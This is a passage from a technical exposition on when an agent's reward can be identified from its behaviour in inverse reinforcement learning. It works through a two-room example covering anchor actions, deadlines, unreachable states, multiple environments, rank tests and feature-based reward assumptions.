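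Econometricians supply the |S| missing equations by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. This normalisation is compatible with any behaviour in the observed environment, but the choice of anchor affects what the observer concludes. In the two rooms, setting the rewards for staying and returning to 0 gives −2.49 for crossing and −0.29 for using the device. Setting the rewards for staying and using the device to 0 instead gives −2.79 for crossing and 0.59 for returning. The same behaviour therefore implies that using the device is 0.29 worse than returning under the first choice of anchors and 0.59 worse under the second.

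An anchor is informative when the observer knows the anchored reward from another source. In John Rust's model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor action is replacement. Kang notes that its payoff, the cost of a new engine, is part of the model's specification and does not have to be inferred from behaviour.

More data cannot replace such knowledge. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees, but they apply to the one reward that a least-squares rule selects from the feasible set. With more data, the estimate approaches that reward, which may not be the agent's actual reward. Observing the same agent in a sufficiently different environment can supply the missing information.

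### How a known deadline helps

One environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues also study agents that act for a fixed number of steps. If the reward function stays the same at every step and the observer knows what the agent receives at the end, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant from how the agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.

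Suppose the agent in the two rooms makes only two choices and receives no reward after that. With the equal-rooms reward, it crosses from A with probability 10% on both steps. With the valuable-room-B reward, it crosses with probability 8.1% on the first step and only 1.5% on the second. Under this second reward, crossing gives a lower immediate reward than staying, so it is worthwhile only if the agent has time to benefit from being in B. On the last step there is no time left, so the agent's choice probabilities depend only on the immediate rewards for staying and crossing. The observer can then use the change in crossing probability between the steps to infer how much the future in B was worth.

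Cao and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for deterministic environments. If the agent can remain in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. The two rooms meet this condition with d = 1.

The method fails if the agent has to alternate between two groups of states. If it had to change rooms at every step, for example, adding c to every reward in A and subtracting c/γ from every reward in B would leave its behaviour unchanged, because the discounted loss at the next step would cancel each gain. The method also requires that the agent can reach every state from where it starts.

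### States that the agent cannot reach

Theorem 1 assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state, but a recording only shows what happens along the paths the agent takes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how this limit changes the conclusion for soft-optimal agents that act for a fixed number of steps. Their result covers continuous states and actions, such as the position of a robot arm, and lets the reward differ from one step to the next.

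Two rewards provably produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference is the sum of potential shaping and a bounded function that is zero, with probability 1, at every state and action along the agent's path. If an observer also knew the policy in unreachable states, the rewards could differ only by potential shaping.

Shaping changes the expected total of every policy by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts. Changing rewards that the agent collects with probability zero does not affect the expected total. Both changes therefore preserve the ranking of policies, including which one is best. The proof of the converse starts with two rewards that give the same trajectories. The logarithms of the action probabilities must then agree along those trajectories, and the formula for the policy implies that the rewards can differ there only by shaping.

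Suppose the door between the rooms is locked, so an agent that tries to cross remains in room A. The observer knows the door is locked, and the agent still tries to cross on 10% of its visits. Staying and trying to cross now lead to the same place, so their future values cancel and their rewards must differ by 2.2λ. With the door open, the observer could not compare immediate rewards this precisely. But the rewards for returning and using the device could still be any numbers, whatever the rewards in room A.

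The states that an exactly optimal demonstrator leaves unvisited depend on its preferences. For example, it may stay out of room B because it dislikes that room. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same events have probability zero for all soft-optimal agents in the same environment, whatever their rewards, because each agent takes every action with positive probability. The unrestricted rewards are therefore those in states that no sequence of actions could reach from the start. We learn nothing about a soft-optimal agent's preferences when it never visits such a state, because no reward could have led it there.

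A state may also be unreachable only at certain times, which matters when rewards can vary by step. An agent that starts in room A cannot be in B on its first step, so any rewards for B on that step would fit the agent's behavior. If the observer assumes that rewards stay the same over time, later visits to B provide the missing information.

In continuous spaces, the theorem also leaves the reward undetermined at single points. A robot arm has probability zero of stopping at exactly 20 degrees, so changing the reward at exactly that angle would not affect its behaviour. This hardly matters in practice, because if we assume the reward is continuous, we can infer it from nearby angles. But if the arm can never reach the region between 90 and 180 degrees, continuity only constrains the reward at the edge of that region.

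### Actions too rare to observe

Under soft optimality, the agent eventually takes every action, but a finite record may not contain all of them. Suppose the observer has watched the agent make n choices in room A without ever crossing. If the agent crosses with probability p on each visit, the chance of seeing no crossing is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The observer can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

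Because the advantage of an action is λ log π(a|s), this gives a bound on how good crossing can be:

Q(A,cross) − V(A) < λ log(3/n).

For n = 10,000, the right-hand side is about −8.1λ. This bound is much stronger than the inequality for an exactly optimal agent, unless λ is close to zero. In that case the bound is also close to zero, and only that inequality remains.

The bound improves slowly, falling by 2.3λ with each tenfold increase in visits. It is −3.5λ after 100 visits and −12.7λ after a million. An observer who wants to be 95% confident about 1,000 unseen actions at once has to replace the 3 with about 10, which weakens the bound at 10,000 visits from −8.1λ to −6.9λ.

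This gives only an upper limit on the advantage. An action with an advantage of −9λ and one with an advantage of −1,000λ would both probably be missing from 10,000 visits, so the observer cannot tell them apart. To get a lower limit, the observer has to see the action at least once, and a few sightings give a rough estimate. For a rare action seen k times, the typical error in the logarithm of its estimated probability is about 1/√k. With four crossings, the typical error in the estimated advantage is about 0.5λ.

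The bound also applies to Q, not to the reward. With λ = 1 and V(A) = 0, if the agent never crosses in 10,000 visits, then r(A,cross) + 0.5·V(B) is below −8.1. A reward of −1,000 for crossing satisfies this even if V(B) is 1,900.

The bound on an untaken action's advantage depends on how many times the agent visited the state in question. Suppose the agent crosses from room A to room B on one visit to A in a thousand and, once in B, returns half the time. A record with 10,000 visits to A will then contain about ten crossings and about 20 choices in B. If an action is missing from those 20 choices, the bound on its advantage is only −1.9λ. Suppose there is also a third room, which the agent enters from B on one choice in a thousand. Because this room is reachable, the theorem doesn't leave its reward completely free, but the observer would need a record with about 500,000 visits to A to expect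 a single visit to it.

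## Observing the same agent in several environments

Suppose the door between the two rooms jams and the agent knows it. As with the locked door, how often the agent tries to cross now depends only on the immediate rewards of "stay" and "cross". With λ = 1, an agent with the equal-rooms reward tries the door on 10% of its visits, as often as it crossed when the door worked. An agent with the valuable-room-B reward tries it on only 1.5%, because it would incur the penalty for crossing and gain nothing.

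The two agents behaved identically while the door worked, but they behave differently once it jams. From the 1.5%, an observer can infer that the immediate reward for crossing is 4.2 lower than for staying. With the door open, the overall loss from crossing was 2.2. The difference of 2.0 must be the discounted benefit of reaching room B, so being in B is worth 4 more than being in A.

### Environments chosen by an experimenter

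*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) study an observer who can choose the agent's environments. According to Cao and colleagues, these papers show that if the agent is exactly optimal and its reward depends only on the state, the observer can identify the reward up to scale and shift by choosing suitable environments. No experiment can do better with such an agent, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the agent's behaviour in any environment.

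A simple experiment shows how choosing the environment can reveal the size of an exactly optimal agent's preferences. Suppose there are three rooms, X, Y and Z, and the agent likes X most and Z least. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the agent's choices, so the experimenter can set R(X) = 1 and R(Z) = 0, leaving only R(Y) unknown. The experimenter puts the agent in Y and gives it two actions. One keeps it in Y forever. The other sends it to X with probability p and to Z otherwise, and it stays forever in whichever room it reaches. The agent takes the gamble if p is greater than R(Y).

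The experimenter starts with p = 0.5. If the agent gambles, R(Y) is at most 0.5, and the experimenter tries 0.25 next. Each new environment halves the range of possible values for R(Y), so ten environments locate it to within a thousandth. Observing the agent in a single environment, for any length of time, would give only one inequality.

The method depends on the reward being a function of the state alone. If choosing the gamble could carry a negative reward of its own, the agent might decline it for that reason, and the experimenter would underestimate how much the agent prefers X to Y. The experimenter also needs complete control over the transition probabilities, and the agent has to know the odds. Researchers who study physicians or car buyers rarely have that control. The task is easier with a soft-optimal agent, because its choice probabilities reflect how strong its preferences are.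 Cao and colleagues show that two environments are then typically enough, even for rewards that depend on the action.

### Why two environments can be enough

Consider a soft-optimal agent that acts in two environments with the same states and actions. Its reward and λ are the same in both, but the transition probabilities or the discount factors differ. The observer knows its policies, π in one environment and π̃ in the other. Let v and ṽ be the agent's value functions, which the observer doesn't know. Each policy expresses the reward in terms of a value function, and both expressions must give the same reward:

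λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')].

Here γ̃ and Ẽ are the discount factor and the expected value in the environment where the agent follows π̃. Each state-action pair gives one such equation, so there are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns.

Now suppose two different pairs of value functions both solve these equations. If we subtract one solution from the other, the logarithms cancel. The differences, w and w̃, must satisfy

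w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state s and action a.

Each side of the equation is potential shaping in a different environment. A solution is therefore a change to the reward that is potential shaping in both environments, so neither policy reveals it.

Constant functions always solve this equation, and they correspond to adding a constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if, in every solution, at least one of w and w̃ is constant. The other function is then constant too, because if w equals c everywhere, the left side is (1 − γ)c for every action, and the only w̃ that gives the same value on the right is the constant (1 − γ)c/(1 − γ̃).

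Their Theorem 2 follows directly. In a value-distinguishing pair, the two policies determine v up to a constant, and the policy and v together determine the reward, so the observer knows the reward up to a constant. The theorem also covers the case where no single reward fits both policies. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 equations and only 20 unknowns, so the equations will rarely have a solution if the two policies come from different rewards. This gives the observer a partial check on the assumption that the agent had the same reward in both environments.

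Suppose the two rooms have a second environment in which "return" and "use" swap effects, so that "return" keeps the agent in B and "use" takes it to A. The discount factor is 0.5 in both environments. The four equations are short enough to solve by hand.

| Action | Original | Swapped | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | to A | to A | w(A) − 0.5w(A) = w̃(A) − 0.5w̃(A) | w(A) = w̃(A) |
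| cross | to B | to B | w(A) − 0.5w(B) = w̃(A) − 0.5w̃(B) | w(B) = w̃(B) |
| return | to A | to B | w(B) − 0.5w(A) = w̃(B) − 0.5w̃(B) | w(A) = w(B) |
| use | to B | to A | w(B) − 0.5w(B) = w̃(B) − 0.5w̃(A) | nothing new |

Since w(A) = w(B), the only remaining freedom is a constant. The swap therefore identifies all four rewards up to a constant.

The policies show the same thing. After the swap, an agent with the equal-rooms reward behaves exactly as before, crossing on 10% of its visits to A and choosing each action half the time in B. An agent with the valuable-room-B reward crosses on 25% of its visits to A and chooses "return" 99.4% of the time in B. Under this reward, "return" always had the higher immediate reward, but in the original environment it took the agent out of room B. After the swap, the agent can choose "return" and stay in room B.

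### When only the discount factor differs

The two environments can have identical transition probabilities if the agents discount the future differently. An extremely impatient agent's choices reveal its immediate preferences within each state, as in the jammed door example. The choices of a patient agent with the same reward then reveal how much the future adds to those preferences.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland and colleagues, develops Cao and colleagues' result into a test for this case. If we compare the equation for w and w̃ across two actions in the same state, the terms w(s) and w̃(s) cancel, so the expected value of γw − γ̃w̃ at the next state must be the same whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property in every state, then γw − γ̃w̃ is a constant, and substituting it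 into the equation shows that w − w̃ is the same constant. Since γ and γ̃ differ, both w and w̃ must be constant, and the observer can identify the reward up to a constant.

The condition concerns how much the agent can influence where it goes. It holds in the two rooms because in either room one action leads to A and the other to B, so a function with the same expected next value under both actions must have the same value in A and B. It fails if both actions always lead to the same place. The observer then learns nothing new from a change in patience, because the agent can't influence its future and so has no reason to consider it when choosing.

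Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They first gave a fitting procedure the exact policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. From each of six random starting points, the procedure found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but it did not recover the true reward. When they added the policy of an agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, the procedure consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were numerical and about a tenth as large as the earlier ones.

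Rolland and colleagues also prove that observing the agent with different discount factors is always enough to identify the reward in one continuous setting, where a single variable evolves linearly with Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic. Outside that setting, they give an example with three states and two actions in which two discount factors are not enough to identify the reward or to predict how the agent would behave with a third.

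### A test that uses no behaviour

Rolland and colleagues point out that Cao and colleagues' definition is hard to check in practice, because it refers to all possible functions w and w̃. They replace it with a count of independent equations. For each action, write the coefficients of w and w̃ as rows of a matrix:

[I − γT_a, I − γ̃T̃_a],

where T_a and T̃_a contain the transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. Stack these blocks for all actions. The rank of the resulting matrix is the number of equations that don't follow from the others. There are 2|S| unknowns, and constants always remain free, so the rank can be at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum, and that this is equivalent to the pair being value-distinguishing.

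In the two rooms, the maximum rank is 3. The swap reaches it because the first three equations in the table are independent and the fourth follows from them. If the two environments were identical, the table would show only that w(A) = w̃(A) and w(B) = w̃(B), and the rank would be 2. The jammed door also reaches rank 3, even though it changes the effect of only one action.

The matrix contains transition probabilities and discount factors but no policies. An experimenter can therefore compare candidate environments before observing the agent in any of them, and add a third if no pair meets the rank condition. With three environments, the unknowns are three value functions, and the rank must reach 3|S| − 1.

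Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 every time, the maximum for 18 states. They also used a grid of 100 squares on which the agent moves up, down, left or right, but with some probability slips to a random neighbouring square. Two versions of the grid, with slip probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, were enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even with a discount factor of 0.9 in both. A single slip probability with two discount factors was also enough.

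Random problems pass the test easily because every action changes every transition probability in its own way. Many realistic environments contain something the agent cannot affect, such as the weather or the economy. Rolland and colleagues prove that the test then fails, however many environments are observed. Suppose the weather changes by itself and the agent gets an extra reward of 5 whenever it is sunny. The agent collects this bonus whatever it does, so the bonus doesn't influence its choices. This remains true if the climate differs between environments, because the agent doesn't control the weather in any of them.

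### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

To predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment, an observer may not need to know about the bonus for sunshine. If the agent still can't affect the weather there, the bonus won't affect its choices. Rolland and colleagues define this precisely by saying that two observed environments *generalise* to a third if every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in both gives the correct soft-optimal policy in the third.

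For a reward inferred from two environments to reliably predict the agent's policy in a third, any change to the reward that is potential shaping in both observed environments must also be potential shaping in the third. Such a change cannot alter the agent's policy there. If the condition fails, some reward fits both observed environments but predicts the wrong policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues state the condition in terms of matrix rank. The third environment's value function adds |S| unknowns, and the rank of the enlarged matrix must rise by exactly |S|. A larger rise would mean that observing the agent in the third environment would reveal more about the reward, so the reward already inferred might be wrong there.

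Two of Rolland and colleagues' experiments use environments that fail the identification test. In one, the agent moves around a grid while the wind pushes it an extra square in a random direction. The state includes the wind direction, which the agent cannot affect, giving 400 states. Observing the agent under more wind distributions narrowed the set of possible rewards, but adding distributions beyond the fourth didn't help. The reward inferred from those four distributions was wrong, but an agent trained on it under an unseen wind distribution followed the correct policy. The researchers conjecture that the number four reflects how many values the wind direction can take.

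The other experiment uses a standard model of corporate investment, in which a firm decides how much to invest given its capital and a productivity level that it doesn't control. With 20 levels of each there are 400 states, so the rank would have to reach 799 to determine the reward up to a constant. Two environments, in which the random shocks to productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of only 552. The reward therefore still had 247 degrees of freedom besides the constant. None of these affected the firm's decisions in a third environment, so the observer could predict those decisions even though the standard deviation there was 0.6, 15 times the larger of the first two.

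These predictions work because the new environments change how the wind or productivity behaves but still give the agent no control over it. If the agent could build a windbreak, a reward for calm weather would start to affect its choices. The observer couldn't know how large that reward was, because no behaviour in the earlier environments depended on it. Prediction therefore depends less on how far the numbers in the new environment differ from the old ones than on whether the agent can influence something it couldn't before.

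### A room that neither environment opens

Add a third room, C, to the two-room example. In C the agent can "rest", which keeps it there, or "leave", which takes it to A. The agent starts in A, and no action in A or B leads to C, before or after the swap.

With unlimited recordings of the agent in both environments, the observer can identify, up to a constant, the rewards for staying, crossing, returning and using the device. The rewards for resting and leaving can still be any numbers, as can the rewards in any state the agent cannot reach.

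The rank test can miss this gap. Suppose that in the second environment "rest" and "leave" also swap effects. The six equations in six unknowns then have rank 5, the maximum for three states, so the pair passes the test and is value-distinguishing. But Theorem 2 and the rank test both assume that the observer knows the agent's policy in every state, and here the observer doesn't know what the agent does in C in either environment. Passing the test means that the observer could work out the rewards in C if they learned the agent's policy there in both environments.

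Knowing the agent's policy in room C isn't enough if the room works the same way in both environments. Suppose someone places the agent in C each time, and "rest" and "leave" keep their original effects. The observer can then work out the agent's preference between resting and leaving, including later consequences, but not how good it is to be in C. For example, adding 5 to the reward for resting and 10 to the reward for leaving doesn't change the agent's behaviour in either environment. An agent that rests for ever gains 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10, and one that leaves at once also gains 10.

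If a third environment keeps C locked and changes only the effects of actions in A and B, the observer can predict the agent's behaviour despite this uncertainty. If the third environment lets "use" take the agent from B into C, the extra 10 makes entering C worth 5 more after discounting, so the rank condition for generalising fails. Observing the agent under further changes to A and B would not have helped. To find out whether the agent would go into C, the observer needs to see it in an environment where it can reach C, or place it in C under at least two sets of rules.

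### Nearly identical environments

The rank test is pass-or-fail, and two nearly identical environments can pass it. Suppose that "return" and "use" swap effects with probability δ on each step. The third row in the table of equations then becomes δ(w(A) − w(B)) = 0. For any δ above zero, this still forces w(A) = w(B), so an observer with perfect knowledge of both policies can identify the reward even if the swap happens once in a million steps.

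With estimated policies the size of δ matters a great deal. The log-odds of one action over another are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With λ = 1, the equations give the extra value of being in B rather than A in the second environment as

ṽ(B) − ṽ(A) = (change in log-odds of "return" over "use" + change in log-odds of "cross" over "stay")/δ,

where the changes are from the original environment to the second one. If δ is 0.01, the observer multiplies any error in these changes by 100. An error of 0.05 in their sum becomes an error of 5 in the value of room B, which is larger than the entire difference between the equal-rooms and valuable-room-B rewards.

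More data can overcome this, but the observer needs a lot of it. Suppose the agent has the equal-rooms reward and the observer wants to estimate v(B) − v(A) with a typical error of 0.1. The observer needs about 3,000 visits to each room in each environment if the swap is complete, and about 29 million if the swap happens on one step in a hundred.

Cao and colleagues warn of this problem in a remark on Theorem 2 and suggest measuring it with the singular values of the system of equations, which describe how strongly the system responds to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the constants. If the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest, some substantial change in the value functions has almost no effect on the policies, so a small error in the policies can produce a large error in the reward. The ratio of the largest to the second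 smallest is 3 for the complete swap and about 330 for a swap on one step in a hundred.

The observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities too. Errors in these estimates are especially misleading for the rank test, since a tiny error can make two identical environments look different and raise the rank to its maximum. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues show that the true environments pass the test if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. Here ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix, measured by how much it can change a vector of length 1. In the two rooms, √(2|A|) times the discount factor is 1, so the singular value only has to exceed ε. The complete swap therefore tolerates errors of up to 0.7. For the one-in-a-hundred swap, the limit is about 0.007, half the size of the difference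 between the two environments. According to their sampling bound, making the estimates ten times more accurate takes about 100 times as many samples.

### The angle between two environments

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no rank test with principal angles, which measure how far apart the directions in two spaces are. It uses these angles to give guarantees for transfer.

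In the two-room example, if we ignore constants, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour in one environment form a straight line, because the behaviour leaves only the relative value of the rooms undetermined. The second environment gives another line, and the two cross at the true reward. The wider the angle between them, the more precisely the observer can locate the crossing point. The angle is about 37 degrees for the complete swap, 19 degrees for the jammed door, and only a third of a degree for the one-in-a-hundred swap.

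Suppose that, because of estimation errors, the observer knows only that the reward lies within a distance e of each line. If the lines cross at 37 degrees, the inferred reward can be up to 3.2e from the truth. If they cross at a third of a degree, it can be more than 300e away. Nearly all of that error is along the lines, which means it is in the relative value of the two rooms.

Limiting the error in the inferred reward also limits the loss from using it in another environment. If every inferred reward is within d of the true one, after allowing for a constant, the value of any policy in any environment with these states and actions is off by at most d/(1 − γ). An agent that plans with the inferred reward therefore loses at most 2d/(1 − γ) compared with one that knows the true reward. This loss is at most 4d when γ = 0.5 and 200d when γ = 0.99. A wide angle keeps d small, which makes transfer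 safer, even to environments unlike either of the observed ones.

The guarantee holds only if the error is limited in every state. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour noted that, in their earlier results, they had to assume uniform state coverage to recover the reward's parameters, meaning that the demonstrations reach all states often enough. Room C violates that assumption, and no angle computed from the transition probabilities can make up for the missing visits.

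### What the two sets of observations must share

The agent must have the same reward in both environments. This assumption is easiest to defend when one agent moves between them, or when its environment changes over time and it adapts, which Rolland and colleagues suggest as a source of data in economics and finance. It is harder to defend for two different people. A patient customer and an impatient one may also differ in what they like, and the method would count any part of that difference that fit the equations as a difference in patience. The leftover equations will reveal some of these cases, but the two-room example has only one.

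Both policies must also come from the same model of behaviour, with a known λ and known discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if another strongly convex function replaces entropy in the agent's objective, but the observer must know which function. They leave open whether this flexibility captures how people behave.

The model of behaviour includes what the agent believes about its surroundings. Suppose the door jams, but an agent with the valuable-room-B reward hasn't noticed and still tries to cross on 10% of its visits. An observer who assumes the agent knows about the jam will conclude that it dislikes crossing only mildly and that room B is worth no more to it than room A. This equal-rooms reward fits the recorded behaviour in both environments perfectly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the leftover equation.

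Finally, the observations must cover the states that the observer wants to make predictions about, though they needn't cover every state in every environment. In the jammed-door example, the observer already knew from the original environment how the agent behaved in room B, so they could learn the value of B by watching the agent in room A. Without any record of choices in B, the observer would need some reason other than behaviour to believe that B's rewards take a particular form.

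## Assumptions that extend the inference to unvisited states

An observer with no record of choices in room B can still infer something about the rewards there by assuming they are related to rewards elsewhere. Researchers have assumed that the reward depends only on the state, that it stays the same over time, that one action's reward is known, or that a few features determine it. Each assumption rules out reward functions that would otherwise fit the behaviour. The assumptions differ in how far they extend the inference beyond visited states and in whether the demonstrator's behaviour could show them to be false.

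### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on the state. An exactly optimal agent starts in A and always stays there, and the observer sets r(A) to 0, so staying for ever is worth 0. Crossing has no penalty of its own, so it is worth half the value of being in B. From B, the agent can return to A and stay there, for a total of r(B), or use the device for ever, for a total of 2r(B). If r(B) were positive, either plan would be better than staying in A, so r(B) must be at most 0.

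The observer has learned something about a room the agent never entered. They can also predict that an agent placed in B would return at once, unless r(B) is exactly 0. Neither conclusion follows if rewards can depend on the action, because the record then also fits the reward that penalizes using the door.

A soft-optimal agent reveals more. Two actions in the same state now have the same immediate reward, so if the agent prefers one of them, the reason must be where it leads. In room A, λ times the log-odds of crossing over staying equals γ(v(B) − v(A)). Suppose λ is 1 and a camera covers only room A, where the agent crosses on 10% of its visits. The log-odds are −2.2, so v(B) is 4.4 lower than v(A). The observer can then work out each state's reward by subtracting what the agent's next options are worth:

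r(s) = v(s) − λ log Σ exp(γE[v(s')]/λ),

where the sum runs over the actions in s. This makes r(B) 4.4 lower than r(A). From one room in one environment, the observer has every reward up to a constant, and predicts that the agent returns from B 90% of the time.

That prediction would be wrong for the demonstrator that returns from B only half the time, and a second camera in B would reveal the mistake. In either room, one action leads to A and the other to B, so under a state-only reward the agent must choose B with the same probability from both rooms. This demonstrator chooses B 10% of the time from A and 50% of the time from B, which no state-only reward can produce.

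Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues gives the general test. A state-only reward can explain a soft-optimal policy exactly when some function v satisfies

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a0|s)) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a0])

for every state s and action a, where a0 is a fixed reference action. There are |S|(|A| − 1) equations and only |S| unknowns, so with more than two actions most policies fail. If no v satisfies them, Cao and colleagues suggest using the one that comes closest. In the two rooms, this puts v(B) 2.2 below v(A), halfway between the 4.4 that fits the choices in A and the 0 that fits those in B. The resulting reward reproduces the behaviour while depending on the action as little as possible, but the observer has again settled the relative value of the rooms by convention.

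More than one state-only reward may fit the behavior. In a deterministic environment, the observer can identify a state-only reward up to a constant if chains of linked states connect all the states (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

Cao and colleagues object that the original statement leaves the role of actions unclear, and that the condition is too weak on some readings. An agent with only one action and random transitions may have all its states linked, but it never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. They prove that linking is necessary and sufficient in deterministic environments. With random transitions, they also require each state to have as many actions with linearly independent effects as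 possible next states.

Linking can fail if, for example, the agent can enter B only through a corridor, the corridor leads only to B, and the agent must return to A after one step in B. The agent then never chooses between B and another state. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the corridor's reward and subtracting 2 from B's leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because it always collects both rewards and the changes cancel after discounting. If the corridor later had a second door back to A, the original and altered reward functions would predict different behaviour.

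The state-only assumption extends the inference to room B because the agent's choices in A depend on what B is worth. If room C is locked, so that no action leads to it from A or B, then r(C) has no effect on any choice the observer sees, and the inference does not extend to C.

### Rewards that stay the same over time

An observer who watches an agent approach a known deadline can identify its reward only by assuming that the reward stays the same at every step. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied this in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for deterministic environments with no final reward. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to any known final reward.

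Their argument starts from the last step. The observer knows what the agent receives afterwards, so the agent's last choices reveal the immediate rewards except for one unknown number per state, the value v(s) of being there with one step left. For a soft-optimal agent, a state's value equals Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) for every action a, so the observer can work backwards along any sequence of actions from the start. The starting state's value is then a known quantity plus a sum of the numbers v(s), each weighted by the expected discounted time the agent spends in s under that sequence. All sequences must give the same starting value, so comparing two of them gives an equation for v.

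An environment has *full action rank* if these lists of visiting times include as many linearly independent lists as there are states. Full action rank and an access condition are together enough to identify the reward up to a constant (Theorem 4). If the access condition holds without full action rank, the reward remains ambiguous.

In the example with two rooms and two choices, an agent that stays first spends 1.5 discounted steps in A and none in B, while an agent that crosses first spends 1 in A and 0.5 in B. These two lists of discounted steps are linearly independent, so the rank is full. The agent whose reward makes room B valuable crosses on 8.1% of first steps and 1.5% of last steps, so its log-odds of crossing are 1.76 lower on the last step. Dividing this difference by γ shows that, with one step left, being in B is worth 3.5 more than being in A.

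The access condition requires that, after some number of steps, the agent could be in any state. Theorem 3 shows that identification is impossible without it. The simplest failure is a state that the agent cannot reach at all, such as the locked room C. The agent's total reward weights each state's reward by the time the agent spends there. For C that time is zero under every sequence of actions, so C's rewards do not affect the total. In the table of visiting times, C has a column of zeros, so the rank cannot be full. A longer record or a later deadline would not change that column.

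The observer also can't determine the overall level of reward in a starting state that the agent leaves for good. Suppose every sequence begins with exactly one step in a lobby. Adding 100 to every reward there raises all totals equally, so the agent's choices stay the same. The observer can learn which exit the agent prefers, but not whether it would return to the lobby if it could.

The reward can be identified even if the agent can't stay in the same state from one step to the next. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states in which the agent can move from A to B or C, from C to B, and from B to A. It can therefore return to A in two steps or three. Because 2 and 3 have no common factor other than 1, the agent can vary how it divides its time, and a deadline of seven steps is enough to identify the reward.

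Assuming that the reward is constant over time lets the observer use behavior at one time to infer rewards at another, but not to infer rewards in other states. With a camera only in room A, the observer would still learn the 3.5, but that number combines the reward for returning with the reward for using the device, and the observer couldn't separate them from the record.

Behaviour can refute this assumption if the record is long enough. With two steps in the two rooms, the observer sees three choice probabilities: one in A on the first step, and one in each room on the last. The rewards have three unknown differences, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. If, after the first step, an agent grew tired of crossing between the rooms, it would look like one that values its time in B. Each extra step adds two probabilities and no unknowns, so the observer may notice that the agent's preferences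 have changed.

### A known reward for one action

Fixing the reward of an anchor action in every state removes all the remaining ambiguity. Magnac and Thesmar's identification result, which Kang treats as the classical one, relies on this assumption. Geng and colleagues also used it in machine learning in 2020.

Suppose the observer knows that the anchor action a0 has reward g(s) in each state s. Putting this into the formula of Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 and rearranging gives

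v(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a0|s) + γE[v(s')|s,a0].

This is the equation for the value of always taking the anchor action and collecting g(s) − λ log π(a0|s) at each step. It has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The observer therefore knows v and every reward in every state, including the constant that behaviour alone cannot determine. In the two rooms with λ = 1, if staying and returning both have reward 0, then v(A) = 0.21 and v(B) = 0.80.

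The equation has a solution for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so behaviour in one environment cannot refute the anchor, though behaviour in a second environment might. With these two anchors, the observer would infer a reward of −2.49 for crossing and predict that the agent tries a jammed door on 7.6% of its visits. An agent with the equal-rooms reward tries it on 10%. Some predictions are the same whatever the anchor, and economists call these identified counterfactuals.

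For an unvisited state, the anchor supplies one reward, and that reward is only as credible as the observer's reason for believing it. In Rust's model of bus engines, the price of a new engine does not depend on how far the bus has run, so an invoice is good evidence of the replacement cost even at a mileage that no bus in the record reached. Replacement also returns the bus to low mileage, which the company knows well, so the observer can work out the value of replacing the engine. The cost of continuing to run the bus at the unvisited mileage remains unknown.

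The same thing happens in the two rooms with a camera only in A. The choices there imply that r(A,cross) + 0.5·v(B) = −2.09. If the reward for returning is 0, going back to A is worth 0.105 to an agent in B, so v(B) must be higher than that and r(A,cross) must be below −2.14. But r(B,use) could still be any number, because a larger penalty for crossing would offset a higher r(B,use).

Researchers who have no direct record of an action's reward, such as an invoice, often set the reward for doing nothing to zero. This assumes that doing nothing is equally pleasant in every state, so it is more than a choice of units. For example, waiting at a bus stop is usually less pleasant in the rain than in the sun. An observer who set the reward for waiting to zero in both cases would wrongly attribute the difference to the rewards for other actions.

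### Rewards built from features

The assumptions so far provide no information about the locked room C, apart from the reward that an anchor fixes there. To predict what an agent would do in C, the observer can assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) lists the features of taking action a in state s and θ lists their weights. The features might be hand-designed reward terms or representations from a pretrained model. If the same weights apply everywhere, the observer can learn them in A and B and use them in C.

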